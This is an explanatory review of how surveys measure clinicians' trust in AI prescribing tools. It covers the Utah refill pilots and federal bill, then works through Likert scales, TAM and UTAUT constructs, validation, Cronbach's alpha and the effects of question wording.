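# Clinician attitudes toward AI drug-recommendation tools: what surveys measure and where Likert-scale trust data fall short

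## AI tools that recommend or prescribe drugs, and why clinicians are surveyed about them

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to measure what doctors, pharmacists, nurse practitioners and other health professionals think of AI software that suggests, checks or issues prescriptions. The questionnaires ask whether clinicians trust the software, how often they think it is right, and how closely a person should supervise it. The subject also became a legal one in 2025 and 2026, when a bill in the US Congress proposed to let AI count as a prescriber and Utah began to test AI that renews prescriptions.

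A "yes" or "no" answer in such a survey means little unless we know which tool the clinician had in mind. The tools differ most in how much of the decision they leave to a person.

### From alerts to autonomous prescribing

Suppose a 62-year-old patient with high blood pressure has taken 5 milligrams of amlodipine, a common drug for the condition, every day for a year and has no refills left. Someone has to decide whether to renew the prescription, at what dose and for how long.

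The simplest tools are advisory, which means they suggest a drug or dose and leave the prescription to the clinician. The doctor types the prescription, and the software checks it. For example, if a doctor prescribes amlodipine for high blood pressure to a patient who takes simvastatin for cholesterol, the software may show an interaction alert, because amlodipine raises the amount of simvastatin in the blood. It may also suggest a dose, such as 10 milligrams of amlodipine if recent blood pressure readings have been high. The doctor acts on the message or dismisses it.

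A chatbot that a doctor consults about treatment options is also an advisory tool, but it requires more input from the doctor than an interaction alert does. The alert appears automatically and uses the patient's record, while the doctor has to describe the patient to the chatbot. The chatbot might then suggest continuing amlodipine, raising the dose, or adding a second drug such as benazepril. If the doctor forgets to mention the patient's swollen ankles, a common side effect of amlodipine, the advice may not suit the patient. The doctor still has to check the answer and write the prescription.

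Under conditional autonomy, the AI fills in a complete prescription, which a clinician can accept, change or veto. For example, a doctor might open a record to find a finished renewal for 90 tablets of 5 milligrams, and would then check the prescription instead of writing it. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had tried such a system in transplant patients, and they describe it in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey of Chinese physicians. The system prescribed a drug to prevent severe graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the recipient's body, and most of the physicians and patients agreed to let it do so.

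Autonomous prescribing goes one step further, with the AI issuing a prescription that no clinician reviews. The best-documented design is the one Utah agreed with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out the steps. The amlodipine patient would open an account, prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for anything more recent. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines,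 the system sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a company physician.

The same software can have conditional autonomy or prescribe autonomously, depending on when physicians review its decisions. For the first 250 patients in the Utah plan, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, which is conditional autonomy. For the next 1,000, the AI prescribes autonomously and physicians review every decision afterwards. The AI continues to prescribe autonomously after that, with physicians reviewing a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent.

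Researchers draw this line in different places. In *The Clinician's Veto*, a survey of US prescribers, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite the Chinese transplant study as the only published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing they know of, although physicians in that trial could veto the drug. Survey respondents may likewise differ on whether an "autonomous" system allows a veto.

### How attitudes became a policy question

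Few studies examine the more autonomous tools. LaRocco and colleagues cite a 2023 systematic review of AI for medication in primary care that found only studies of assistive systems. Lawmakers and regulators have already begun to act on more autonomous tools despite the limited research.

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, on 7 January 2025. Federal law lets pharmacists dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and the bill would allow an AI system to be one. The system would need both authorization to prescribe from the state involved and approval, clearance or authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices. (LaRocco and colleagues describe the test as authorization by the state *or* the FDA, which would be much weaker.)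 Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, a tracking page last updated in April 2026, lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

Utah did not need the bill because it has a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets officials suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time. On 6 January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic would use the sandbox to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including amlodipine. The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only afterwards, and objected in a letter of 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department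 of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), issued the next day.

The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press a clinical reason (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer, and Smith often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, replied that the system had so far erred towards caution and often passed uncontroversial cases to doctors.

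Early figures give some support to both. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August 2026 that the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing the AI's work. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and counting approval by either raises agreement to 97 percent. Physicians judged the AI overly cautious in 31 percent of the clinical cases that it referred instead of renewing. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so these figures are a weak test of safety. In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious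 safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

Utah has since tightened the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, each group of medicines must now separately reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can leave the first phase. The office has also taken butalbital (a headache medicine) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats) off the list. Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and any continuation requires a new decision by the office.

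The programme no longer covers only refills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot by the company Nolla Health, under way since September, in which an AI chooses a first prescription for adults with acne, limited to creams and other topical drugs. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. Clinicians who would accept an AI that renews amlodipine might well refuse one that starts a treatment, so survey answers about refills do not carry over to this pilot.

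Neither pilot settles what federal law requires. States license the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates software that performs a medical function. Since 2016, a federal statute has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. According to LaRocco and colleagues, FDA guidance issued in January 2026 clarifies which decision-support software counts as a medical device and places autonomous agents under FDA regulation. An advisory tool may therefore avoid device review if a doctor can check its reasoning, but a system that prescribes amlodipine autonomously should be subject to review.

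The FDA has cleared no autonomous prescribing service, according to the same paper, and in July an agency spokesperson told Perrone that it had not authorized any AI chatbots. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought authorization. In October, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same issue about Nolla Health, telling ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones.

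Clinicians' opinions matter partly because these tools can depend on their cooperation. In Utah, every AI-generated refill is issued under a licensed physician's name, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and a pharmacist still has to fill it. If physicians won't allow their names to be used, or pharmacists send every renewal back, the arrangement fails even if the software is good.

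### Trust, reliance and Likert items

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a tool when a wrong answer could do harm. It is an attitude, so a doctor who is willing to let software renew the amlodipine without review trusts it, even if no such software has reached the doctor's clinic. Reliance is what a person does with the advice, which may be to follow, change or ignore it. A doctor who clicks "approve" on the finished renewal relies on the system, perhaps out of trust or because forty more renewals are waiting. The 91 percent agreement in Utah reflects reviewers' decisions on individual cases. It does not measure whether those physicians would want the system to run without them.

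More trust is not always better. Trust is calibrated when it is higher for correct advice than for wrong advice. For example, a doctor with calibrated trust might readily accept a routine amlodipine renewal but hesitate when the system renews the drug for a patient whose blood pressure has dropped too low. Researchers cannot check calibration without knowing which pieces of advice were correct, and a questionnaire about AI in general does not provide that information.

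Most surveys of trust use Likert items, named after Rensis Likert, the psychologist who introduced the method in 1932. A Likert item is a statement or question with ordered answer options. For example, a doctor might rate "I would trust this software to renew a stable blood-pressure prescription" on five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale combines the answers to several such items into a score for one construct, the unobserved quality that the items are meant to measure. A doctor who answers three trust items with 4, 3 and 5 out of 5 scores 12 out of 15, or an average of 4. Many writers call a single item a "Likert scale", which hides the difference between one item and a tested set of items.

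Headlines usually report a top-two-box percentage, the share of respondents who chose either of the two most favourable options, without giving the item or the scale. If 10 of 100 doctors strongly agree with the statement about blood-pressure renewals, 35 agree, 30 are neutral and 25 disagree to some degree, the figure is 45 percent. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that 1,951 of 2,708 physicians, or 72.0 percent, agreed or strongly agreed that AI will eventually transform the healthcare industry. A physician could agree with that statement about the industry's future without trusting any existing tool to prescribe a drug.

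### What people use the results for

People use survey results to design tools, predict whether clinicians will adopt them, and argue for or against rules. LaRocco and colleagues use one survey of 136 prescribers for all three purposes, but settling a legal question takes different evidence from settling a design question.

A survey can show designers what clinicians would like to see. The US team, for instance, asked what an AI should display when it hands an uncertain case to a doctor. Finding out whether the preferred display leads to better prescriptions requires an experiment in which clinicians work through the same cases with different displays and researchers count the errors.

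In the Chinese survey, 78.2 percent of physicians predicted that they would be ready to adopt drug-prescribing AI within five years. Checking that prediction requires going back to the same physicians later and recording what they use. Even physicians who sincerely want to use such a system may not do so if their hospital never buys it or the law forbids it.

Survey answers carry the most weight in arguments about rules, but a count of supporters and opponents is hard to interpret because people oppose these tools for different reasons. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose template is the basis for many of the state bills to license AI medical services, told Perrone that the resistance comes mainly from economic fears among health workers. Smith's objection was about bleeding ulcers. A doctor worried about income and a doctor worried about ulcers would both tick "oppose".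 Even unanimous opposition wouldn't show how often the AI renews a drug it should have stopped. Measuring that requires records of its errors and harms, compared with those of doctors handling the same refills. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have demanded refill data before the launch. Attitudes are direct evidence for one kind of rule, though. If a law makes physicians responsible for prescriptions that an AI has written, it matters whether they would accept that role, and asking them is the natural way to find out.

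## What items on trust, accuracy, usefulness and intention measure

Many of the questions that clinicians now answer about AI come from earlier research on other people and other machines. The questions on usefulness and intention come mostly from studies of office software, and those on trust from studies of automated machinery. Some of these questions fit drug decisions badly, and several that sound alike measure different things.

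### Where the questions come from

In the 1980s, researchers had few tested ways to predict whether employees would accept a new computer system. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) developed scales for two beliefs that might predict acceptance: that a system would improve one's job performance (perceived usefulness) and that using it would take no effort (perceived ease of use). These beliefs form the core of the technology acceptance model (TAM), which holds that people intend to use a system, and then use it, largely because they find it useful and easy to use.

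Rival models followed, and *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) merged eight prominent ones into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). In UTAUT, usefulness becomes "performance expectancy" and ease of use becomes "effort expectancy". The model also adds social influence, the belief that people who matter want one to use the system, and facilitating conditions, such as having the equipment and someone to call for help. In the model, performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence predict the intention to use a system. Intention and facilitating conditions predict use.

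UTAUT has no construct for trust or risk. One of the systems the team tested it on managed service contracts at an electronics retailer, where a mistake is unlikely to injure anyone. One of UTAUT's four performance-expectancy items is about the chance of getting a raise, which has little to do with whether a pharmacist finds an interaction checker useful.

The trust questions come from a separate source, a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed in 2000 from words that people link to trust in machines. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely used self-report measure of trust in automation. Some items are about the respondent, such as "I am confident in the system". Others are about the machine, such as "The system is reliable" or "The system is deceptive".

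Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, object that most such questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness, which is a belief about the system, instead of trust. A doctor can hold that belief without trusting the system. For example, a doctor may believe that a program renews amlodipine correctly 99 times in 100 and still refuse to depend on it, because a wrong renewal might make a patient faint.

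Researchers often have no separate scale for perceived accuracy and instead include it in statements like "The system is reliable". *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review, describes a questionnaire on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet a given criterion. Doctors could likewise estimate how many of 100 renewals a program would get right. This would be more informative than an answer like "somewhat agree" because researchers could compare the number with the program's record.

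The table gives a sample item for each construct, with something that a doctor who agrees with it has not yet told us.

| Construct | Sample item | What agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness (performance expectancy) | "I would find the system useful in my job" | Whether the doctor would follow its advice unchecked |
| Ease of use (effort expectancy) | "I would find the system easy to use" | Whether the advice is any good |
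| Social influence | "People who influence my behavior think that I should use the system" | The doctor's own opinion |
| Facilitating conditions | "I have the resources necessary to use the system" | Whether the doctor wants to use it |
| Intention | "I intend to use the system", within a stated number of months | Whether the doctor has a choice |
| Perceived accuracy | "The system is reliable" | How many errors the doctor expects |
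| Trust | "I can trust the system" | For which drugs, and with how much checking |

Respondents may not separate these constructs as clearly as researchers do. In *Trust in and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine*, 22 respondents rated how much each of 19 factors, such as clinicians' knowledge of AI, matters for trust and for acceptance. Their trust and acceptance ratings were nearly the same for 18 of the 19 factors. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people may answer questions about trust and acceptance in much the same way.

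### How researchers validate a questionnaire

Validation means collecting evidence that a set of items measures what it is meant to measure. Kopka and colleagues carried out every common validation step. Their scale is for the public, not clinicians, but the procedure is the same.

The team started with 60 statements written by a language model and used software to remove near-duplicates and items that did not group consistently, which left 28. Ten experts then judged whether each statement was relevant to trust or distrust, and ten statements remained. Next, 30 laypeople rated how clear those statements were, a step that catches wording that makes sense only to the people who wrote it.

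Next, 385 people in the UK each read a medical case and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They read advice from an AI, chose again, and filled in the questionnaire. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. An exploratory analysis finds these groups, called factors, from the data, while a confirmatory analysis tests groups chosen in advance. Two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than one. The items' "loadings", which show how closely each item follows its factor, were between 0.80 and 0.90, where values near 1 are the strongest.

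Researchers choose the names for the groups of items that factor analysis finds, so those names need checking against the items. Li, Sheehan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Pharmacists' Use and Perception of AI Chatbots in Pharmacy Practice*, gave 194 US pharmacists a questionnaire adapted from the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM). The 13 items in the main analysis were meant to measure several constructs, but the answers fell into two groups, which the team named "perceived risk" and "attitude toward technology". Only one of the 13 items contains the word "trust": "I trust the opinions of my friends or colleagues about using AI chatbots". This item is about trust in friends or colleagues, and it loaded weakly (0.44) on the attitude group.

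The hardest step in validating a trust questionnaire is comparing its scores with something measured outside the questionnaire. Kopka and colleagues recorded which of the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's advice switched to the AI's choice. Trust scores correlated with switching at 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common, about 12 percent. For the Jian questionnaire, the correlation was 0.24, which means about 6 percent shared variation. The team counts any correlation above 0.30 as evidence of validity, which is a lenient standard if the aim is to predict who will follow advice.

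Trust ratings correlate much more strongly with stated intentions. McGrath and colleagues had members of the public read about an AI tool, such as a medical diagnosis app, that had worked well or badly. In their item analysis, agreement with "I can trust the system" correlated at 0.81 to 0.92 with the stated intention to follow the tool's recommendations. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 0.35 for switching, because the studies used different tasks and a yes-or-no outcome tends to produce lower correlations. Still, an intention that people report minutes after rating their trust is hardly an independent check on that rating. Better evidence for the Jian questionnaire is that its scores varied with the tool's reported performance. Trust in the diagnosis app averaged 4.7 out of 7 among people who read that it had worked well and 2.7 among those who read that it had worked badly.

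TrAAIT, published in 2023, is a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' trust in AI. Its developers drafted it with 93 doctors, nurses and other clinicians who used an AI communication application, then tested it at an urban cancer centre on 73 clinicians who used speech-to-text software to write notes. The final version has 20 items and takes about five minutes. It treats trust as the result of credible information, a valuable application and reliability. Trust scores explained 56 percent of the variation in clinicians' willingness to adopt the tool.

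The same survey measured that willingness, so TrAAIT also lacks an outside criterion. Both samples were far smaller than the 300 people that Kopka and colleagues give as the usual minimum for a confirmatory factor analysis. Neither application recommended drugs. A clinician can spot a misheard word in a note by rereading it, but a wrong dose may look normal, so TrAAIT would need a new test before anyone used it for prescribing tools.

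Researchers also build new surveys from parts of existing ones. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* (2026) draws its trust construct from UTAUT and TrAAIT, its acceptance measure from TAM, and its perception and readiness measures from two other instruments. Even if each source was validated, the combined survey needs to be validated again, because items that were distinct in their original questionnaires may overlap in the new one.

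### What Cronbach's alpha can and cannot show

Most papers report one number as evidence that a scale works. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, the degree to which people who score high on one item also score high on the others. For a scale of *k* items the formula is:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If answers to the items are unrelated, high and low answers cancel out, the variance of the totals is no larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread much more widely and alpha approaches 1.

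Suppose five doctors rate three statements about trusting a program to renew amlodipine, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Doctor | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

Each of the three items has a variance of 2.5, so the item variances add up to 7.5. The totals have a variance of 19. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 7.5/19), or 0.91, well above the minimum of 0.70 that researchers usually accept.

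The three statements could be replaced with "The program would save me time", "The program would cut my paperwork" and "The program would shorten my day". If the doctors gave the same answers, alpha would still be 0.91, because it is calculated only from the answers, but the scale would now measure convenience. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, can also raise alpha.

A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single thing. When all items have the same variance, the formula simplifies to α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between pairs of items. Suppose a scale has ten items, five on trust and five on ease of use. Items on the same subject correlate at 0.6, and items on different subjects do not correlate at all. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 are on the same subject, so the average correlation is 0.27. Alpha is then 0.78, which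 would be considered acceptable even though the scale mixes two unrelated constructs. The Jian questionnaire has a milder version of this problem. It was designed to measure trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, and McGrath and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.94, but their factor analysis split the items into two groups, roughly the negative statements and the positive ones.

Trying to raise alpha can also make a scale worse, because the easiest way to do it is to ask nearly the same question several times. Venkatesh and colleagues kept only the items with the highest loadings in their final test of UTAUT, and they warned that this favours similar items over coverage of the whole construct. A trust scale for prescribing tools could reach an alpha of 0.95 with five versions of "I am confident in the program" and have no item about what happens when the program is wrong.

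Alpha is also an estimate, and it can be very imprecise in a small sample. *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023) tested a chatbot that helps clinicians assess and manage bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians and medical students filled in a questionnaire adapted from UTAUT before and after treating a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. For the four items on facilitating conditions, alpha was 0.63, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.90. That range is compatible with items that have almost nothing in common as well as with an excellent scale. The study enrolled 55 people, but Chan and colleagues do not state how many were included in the alpha calculations. An interval that wide fits about ten respondents, whereas 55 would have given roughly 0.44 to 0.76.

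The five trust items did better, with an alpha of 0.92 and an interval from 0.81 to 0.98. But the paper's sample trust item is "I believe AI-CDSS is reliable" (AI clinical decision support system). This is a belief about the system, so Kopka's objection applies however precise the alpha is.

### What a path from trust to intention means

In *Beyond willingness*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2026) applied UTAUT to drug decisions by surveying 338 hospital pharmacists in China about AI that helps select drugs, recommend doses and detect interactions. Four experts developed the questionnaire and 30 pharmacists piloted it. The team added technology trust and perceived risk to the UTAUT constructs, for a total of eight, and measured each with three items on a five-point agreement scale. They defined technology trust as confidence in a system's reliability, accuracy and technical competence, so their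 trust score includes perceived accuracy.

The team then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates the links between all the constructs at once. The coefficient for the link from trust to intention was 0.252. If two pharmacists gave the same answers on usefulness, ease, social influence and risk, but one scored a standard deviation higher on trust, the model predicts that this pharmacist's intention would be about a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

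| Path | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Performance expectancy to intention | 0.308 |
| Social influence to intention | 0.290 (not significant) |
| Effort expectancy to intention | 0.274 |
| Technology trust to intention | 0.252 |
| Perceived risk to intention | −0.164 |
| Intention to usage | 0.676 |
| Facilitating conditions to usage | 0.326 |

These survey results cannot show that a hospital would get pharmacists to use the software by raising their trust in it. The researchers assumed that trust affects intention, and answers collected on one occasion cannot confirm that direction. Some 57 percent of these pharmacists already used such a system at least three times a week, and they may trust it because they have seen it catch errors. General enthusiasm for AI could also raise every answer at once. That might explain why trust correlated at 0.68 with facilitating conditions, which are about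 the hospital's equipment and support, since there is no obvious reason for confidence in an algorithm to be so closely related to the quality of technical support.

Trust and intention may not be distinct constructs in these data. A standard check averages the squared loadings of a construct's items, which gives the share of the items' variation that the construct accounts for. The square root of that average should be larger than the construct's correlation with any other construct. The trust items loaded at 0.628, 0.671 and 0.703, so the average is 0.45 and its square root is 0.67. Trust correlated with intention at 0.694, so it fails the check. Xie and colleagues report that it passes, but the average they give for trust, 0.717, does not match the loadings they report.

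There is a similar problem with social influence. The team describes this path as just short of significance (p = 0.053), but the coefficient and standard error in the paper imply a p-value of about 0.13. The estimate is so imprecise that colleagues' opinions could matter more than trust or not at all. The team suggests that pharmacists vary in how much they heed others because hospitals lack clear standards for using AI. Whether use is compulsory may also make a difference. When Venkatesh and colleagues compared the older models, they found that social pressure affected intentions where employers required a system but had no detectable effect where use was voluntary.

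The strongest path in the model, from intention to usage, needs the most caution. Xie and colleagues refer to "actual use behavior", but their usage score consists of three more self-rated items from the same questionnaire. A pharmacist who wants to appear modern or consistent can rate both intention and use highly. Venkatesh and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring intention first and then using computer logs to record how long each employee spent on the system over the following months. Intention predicted logged use, but intention and a measure of perceived control together explained only 35 to 39 percent of the variation. Another test of TAM, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, also measured actual use instead of self-reported use, in its case of an email system.

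In the pharmacist survey, respondents who reported more trust also reported stronger intentions to use the software, and differences in how useful, easy or risky they found it did not fully account for the link. Trust is therefore worth testing as a possible cause of those intentions. For example, a hospital could show a random half of its pharmacists the evidence behind each dose recommendation and compare how the two groups use the software.

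### A ranking labelled as behaviour

Labels can mislead even when the questions are clear. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) reports that physicians showed more "behavioral trust" in an AI that can use tools, such as guideline searches and clinical calculators, than in AIs without them. Three physicians judged answers to 315 cases from medical examinations, textbooks and similar sources, 115 of which were about treatment. For a woman with asthma and a racing heart, an AI without tools recommended adenosine. The AI with tools found a guideline warning that adenosine can constrict the airways of such patients, and recommended verapamil instead.

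The paper defines behavioural trust as "the objective manifestation of reliance". To measure it, physicians ranked the answers of three AI systems from best to worst in response to the question "which model's clinical decisions am I willing to adopt?" They treated no patients and wrote no prescriptions, so their rankings show stated willingness, which is much closer to UTAUT's intention than to reliance. The abstract still calls this "behavioral reliance", so someone who reads only the abstract could easily believe that the study observed doctors acting on AI advice.

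The ranking is also hard to interpret, because one system had to come first in every case. The AI with tools ranked first in 49 percent of cases, but only 35 percent of its answers were correct. Yan and colleagues found that 24 percent of its wrong answers ranked first, and they count these as over-reliance. Some of these may have been the least bad of three wrong answers, which a physician would have rejected in practice. A fourth option, "none of these", would have distinguished preferring an answer from being willing to use it.

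The physicians clearly preferred the AI with tools, and their preference is more credible because they did not know which system had produced which answer. With 315 cases, the result is unlikely to be due to which cases the team happened to choose, but it could still be due to which three physicians happened to take part.

### When one question is enough

Many researchers skip the scale and ask a single question about trust, mainly to save time. Answering twelve items after every recommendation would interrupt the task they want to study, and even the five minutes TrAAIT takes is a long time between patients. Short surveys may also get more replies, since every extra page gives a busy pharmacist another chance to stop. Li and colleagues sent three reminders and offered a 10-dollar gift card, but got usable answers from only 194 of the 1,877 pharmacists they invited. Their survey cannot show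 whether a shorter form would have done better.

A single well-chosen item can measure most of what a longer scale does. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, "I can trust the system" correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with the total score on the other items. The team still recommends three items as a compromise, adding "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable". Kopka and colleagues offer a four-item version of their scale.

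The extra items reduce random error, because misreading one question or clicking the wrong box has less effect on an average of several answers. The five trust items in Kopka's scale correlated at 0.75 on average. The simplified alpha formula then gives a reliability of 0.75 for one item, 0.86 for two and 0.94 for five. One item may therefore be good enough to estimate the average trust of a thousand doctors, whose random errors largely cancel out, but it is a poor basis for deciding which individual doctors trust a tool too much.

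Surveying more people will not fix a question that they understand in different ways. If half the doctors take "trust" to mean that the program is usually right and the other half that they would let it prescribe unsupervised, a single item combines their answers without showing the difference. Single questions work best when they describe one decision, such as "Would you let this program renew amlodipine for a stable patient without checking the prescription?"

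## How wording, definitions and answer options shape responses

Two doctors with the same opinion of a prescribing tool may answer differently if one reads about "AI" and the other about "a program that suggests doses". Answers can also depend on what the question compares the tool with, which answer options it offers and which questions came before it. Most experiments on these effects tested the general public, so they show which faults to look for in clinician surveys, but not how much those faults affect doctors' and pharmacists' answers.

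### "AI", a task or a named product

Researchers can call the same software "AI", "an algorithm" or "a computer program". In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked 622 members of the public to read about a workplace decision, such as which machine part a factory employee should check, and varied the name of the decision-maker. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence".

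No name got the most favourable trust ratings for every task. The name "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings for evaluating call-centre staff and the least favourable for assigning machine checks. The name could also change a study's conclusion. For machine checks, people trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a human manager, but their trust in a "computer program" did not differ significantly from their trust in the manager.

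The task can affect ratings far more than the system's name. In another experiment by the same team, 397 people rated how well a system performs 13 tasks, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better than a human). The ten names tested changed the ratings by less than 0.2 points, but "artificial intelligence" scored about 3.7 for identifying faces and 2.5 for recommending medical therapy. Langer and colleagues suspect that the explicit comparison with humans weakened the effect of the names, because people may have treated every name as "not a human".

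Human-like descriptions of AI products may affect trust less than critics of AI marketing fear. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 954 people read about fictitious AI products. Overall, those who read human-like descriptions were no more likely to trust the products than those who read plainer ones. The participants were laypeople, and doctors who have used risk scores and dose calculators for years may react differently to a word like "algorithm".

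The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' organisation, prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which stresses that the software assists people. The title of its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) uses this term, but the printed questions ask about "AI use cases" and "any AI system", so the answers reflect what physicians understand "AI" to mean. The definition of "use" also matters. The summary reports that over 80 percent of physicians use AI professionally, but that figure includes 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers.

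Questions about AI in general also leave doctors to imagine what it will do. Axios' *Majority of doctors worry about AI driving clinical decisions, survey shows* covers a 2023 Medscape survey of 1,043 physicians. About 65 percent were concerned that AI could replace their clinical judgement, while 56 percent were enthusiastic about AI in a support role. An executive at an AI company took this to mean that doctors worry about AI as a general concept but like it for specific tasks. However, the questions also differ because one is about replacement and the other about support. The shares add up to 121 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 21 percent of the physicians were both concerned and enthusiastic. Those views are consistent, since a doctor can welcome a program that lists alternatives to amlodipine and still object to one that chooses between them.

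Survey questions about trust are more informative when they specify the type of patient. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75 percent of 57 clinicians trusted AI for stable ward patients, but only 44 percent did for critically ill patients in intensive care.

Even a question about one product can be too broad. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* describes a survey of 56 clinicians about an algorithm that detects fractures. Thirty-eight agreed that they trusted it to detect fractures correctly. Another eight chose "other" and explained that they trusted it as support, but not without their own assessment. Fifty-four felt more confident when the algorithm found a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it found nothing. Similarly, a pharmacist may trust a drug-interaction checker's alerts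 but not assume that a prescription without an alert is safe, and a question about trust in "the checker" would miss the difference.

### Compared with whom

Tappeiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, surveyed 106 eye doctors in Switzerland. About 80 percent agreed that AI could support diagnostics, but only 34 percent believed it could match the accuracy of experienced ophthalmologists, and only 12.1 percent trusted AI recommendations as much as those of colleagues. A news report could present this survey as showing either overwhelming support or overwhelming distrust, depending on which answer it quoted.

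A tool that helps with one patient in fifty "could support" diagnostics. Trusting a tool as much as a colleague is a much higher standard. It is also vague, since a trainee may think of a professor and a professor may think of a trainee. Disagreement with the colleague statement is ambiguous too, because a doctor who trusts AI more than colleagues could reasonably disagree.

Not all of the other 87.9 percent rejected the comparison. The average answer was 2.53 on a five-point scale, which is only possible if at least 16 percent of respondents chose the neutral option.

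Doctors may also judge a specific piece of advice differently from "AI recommendations" in the abstract. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment in which physicians received correct advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. They rated the quality of the "AI" advice higher. This suggests that doctors can trust AI less than they trust colleagues without marking down good advice from it. The result does not contradict the Swiss survey, because the physicians were different people and rated only correct advice.

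Laypeople reacted in the opposite way. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice as less reliable when it was labelled "AI" than when it was labelled "human". The difference was small, at 0.28 standard deviations. Advice labelled "human + AI" was rated no more reliable than advice labelled "AI".

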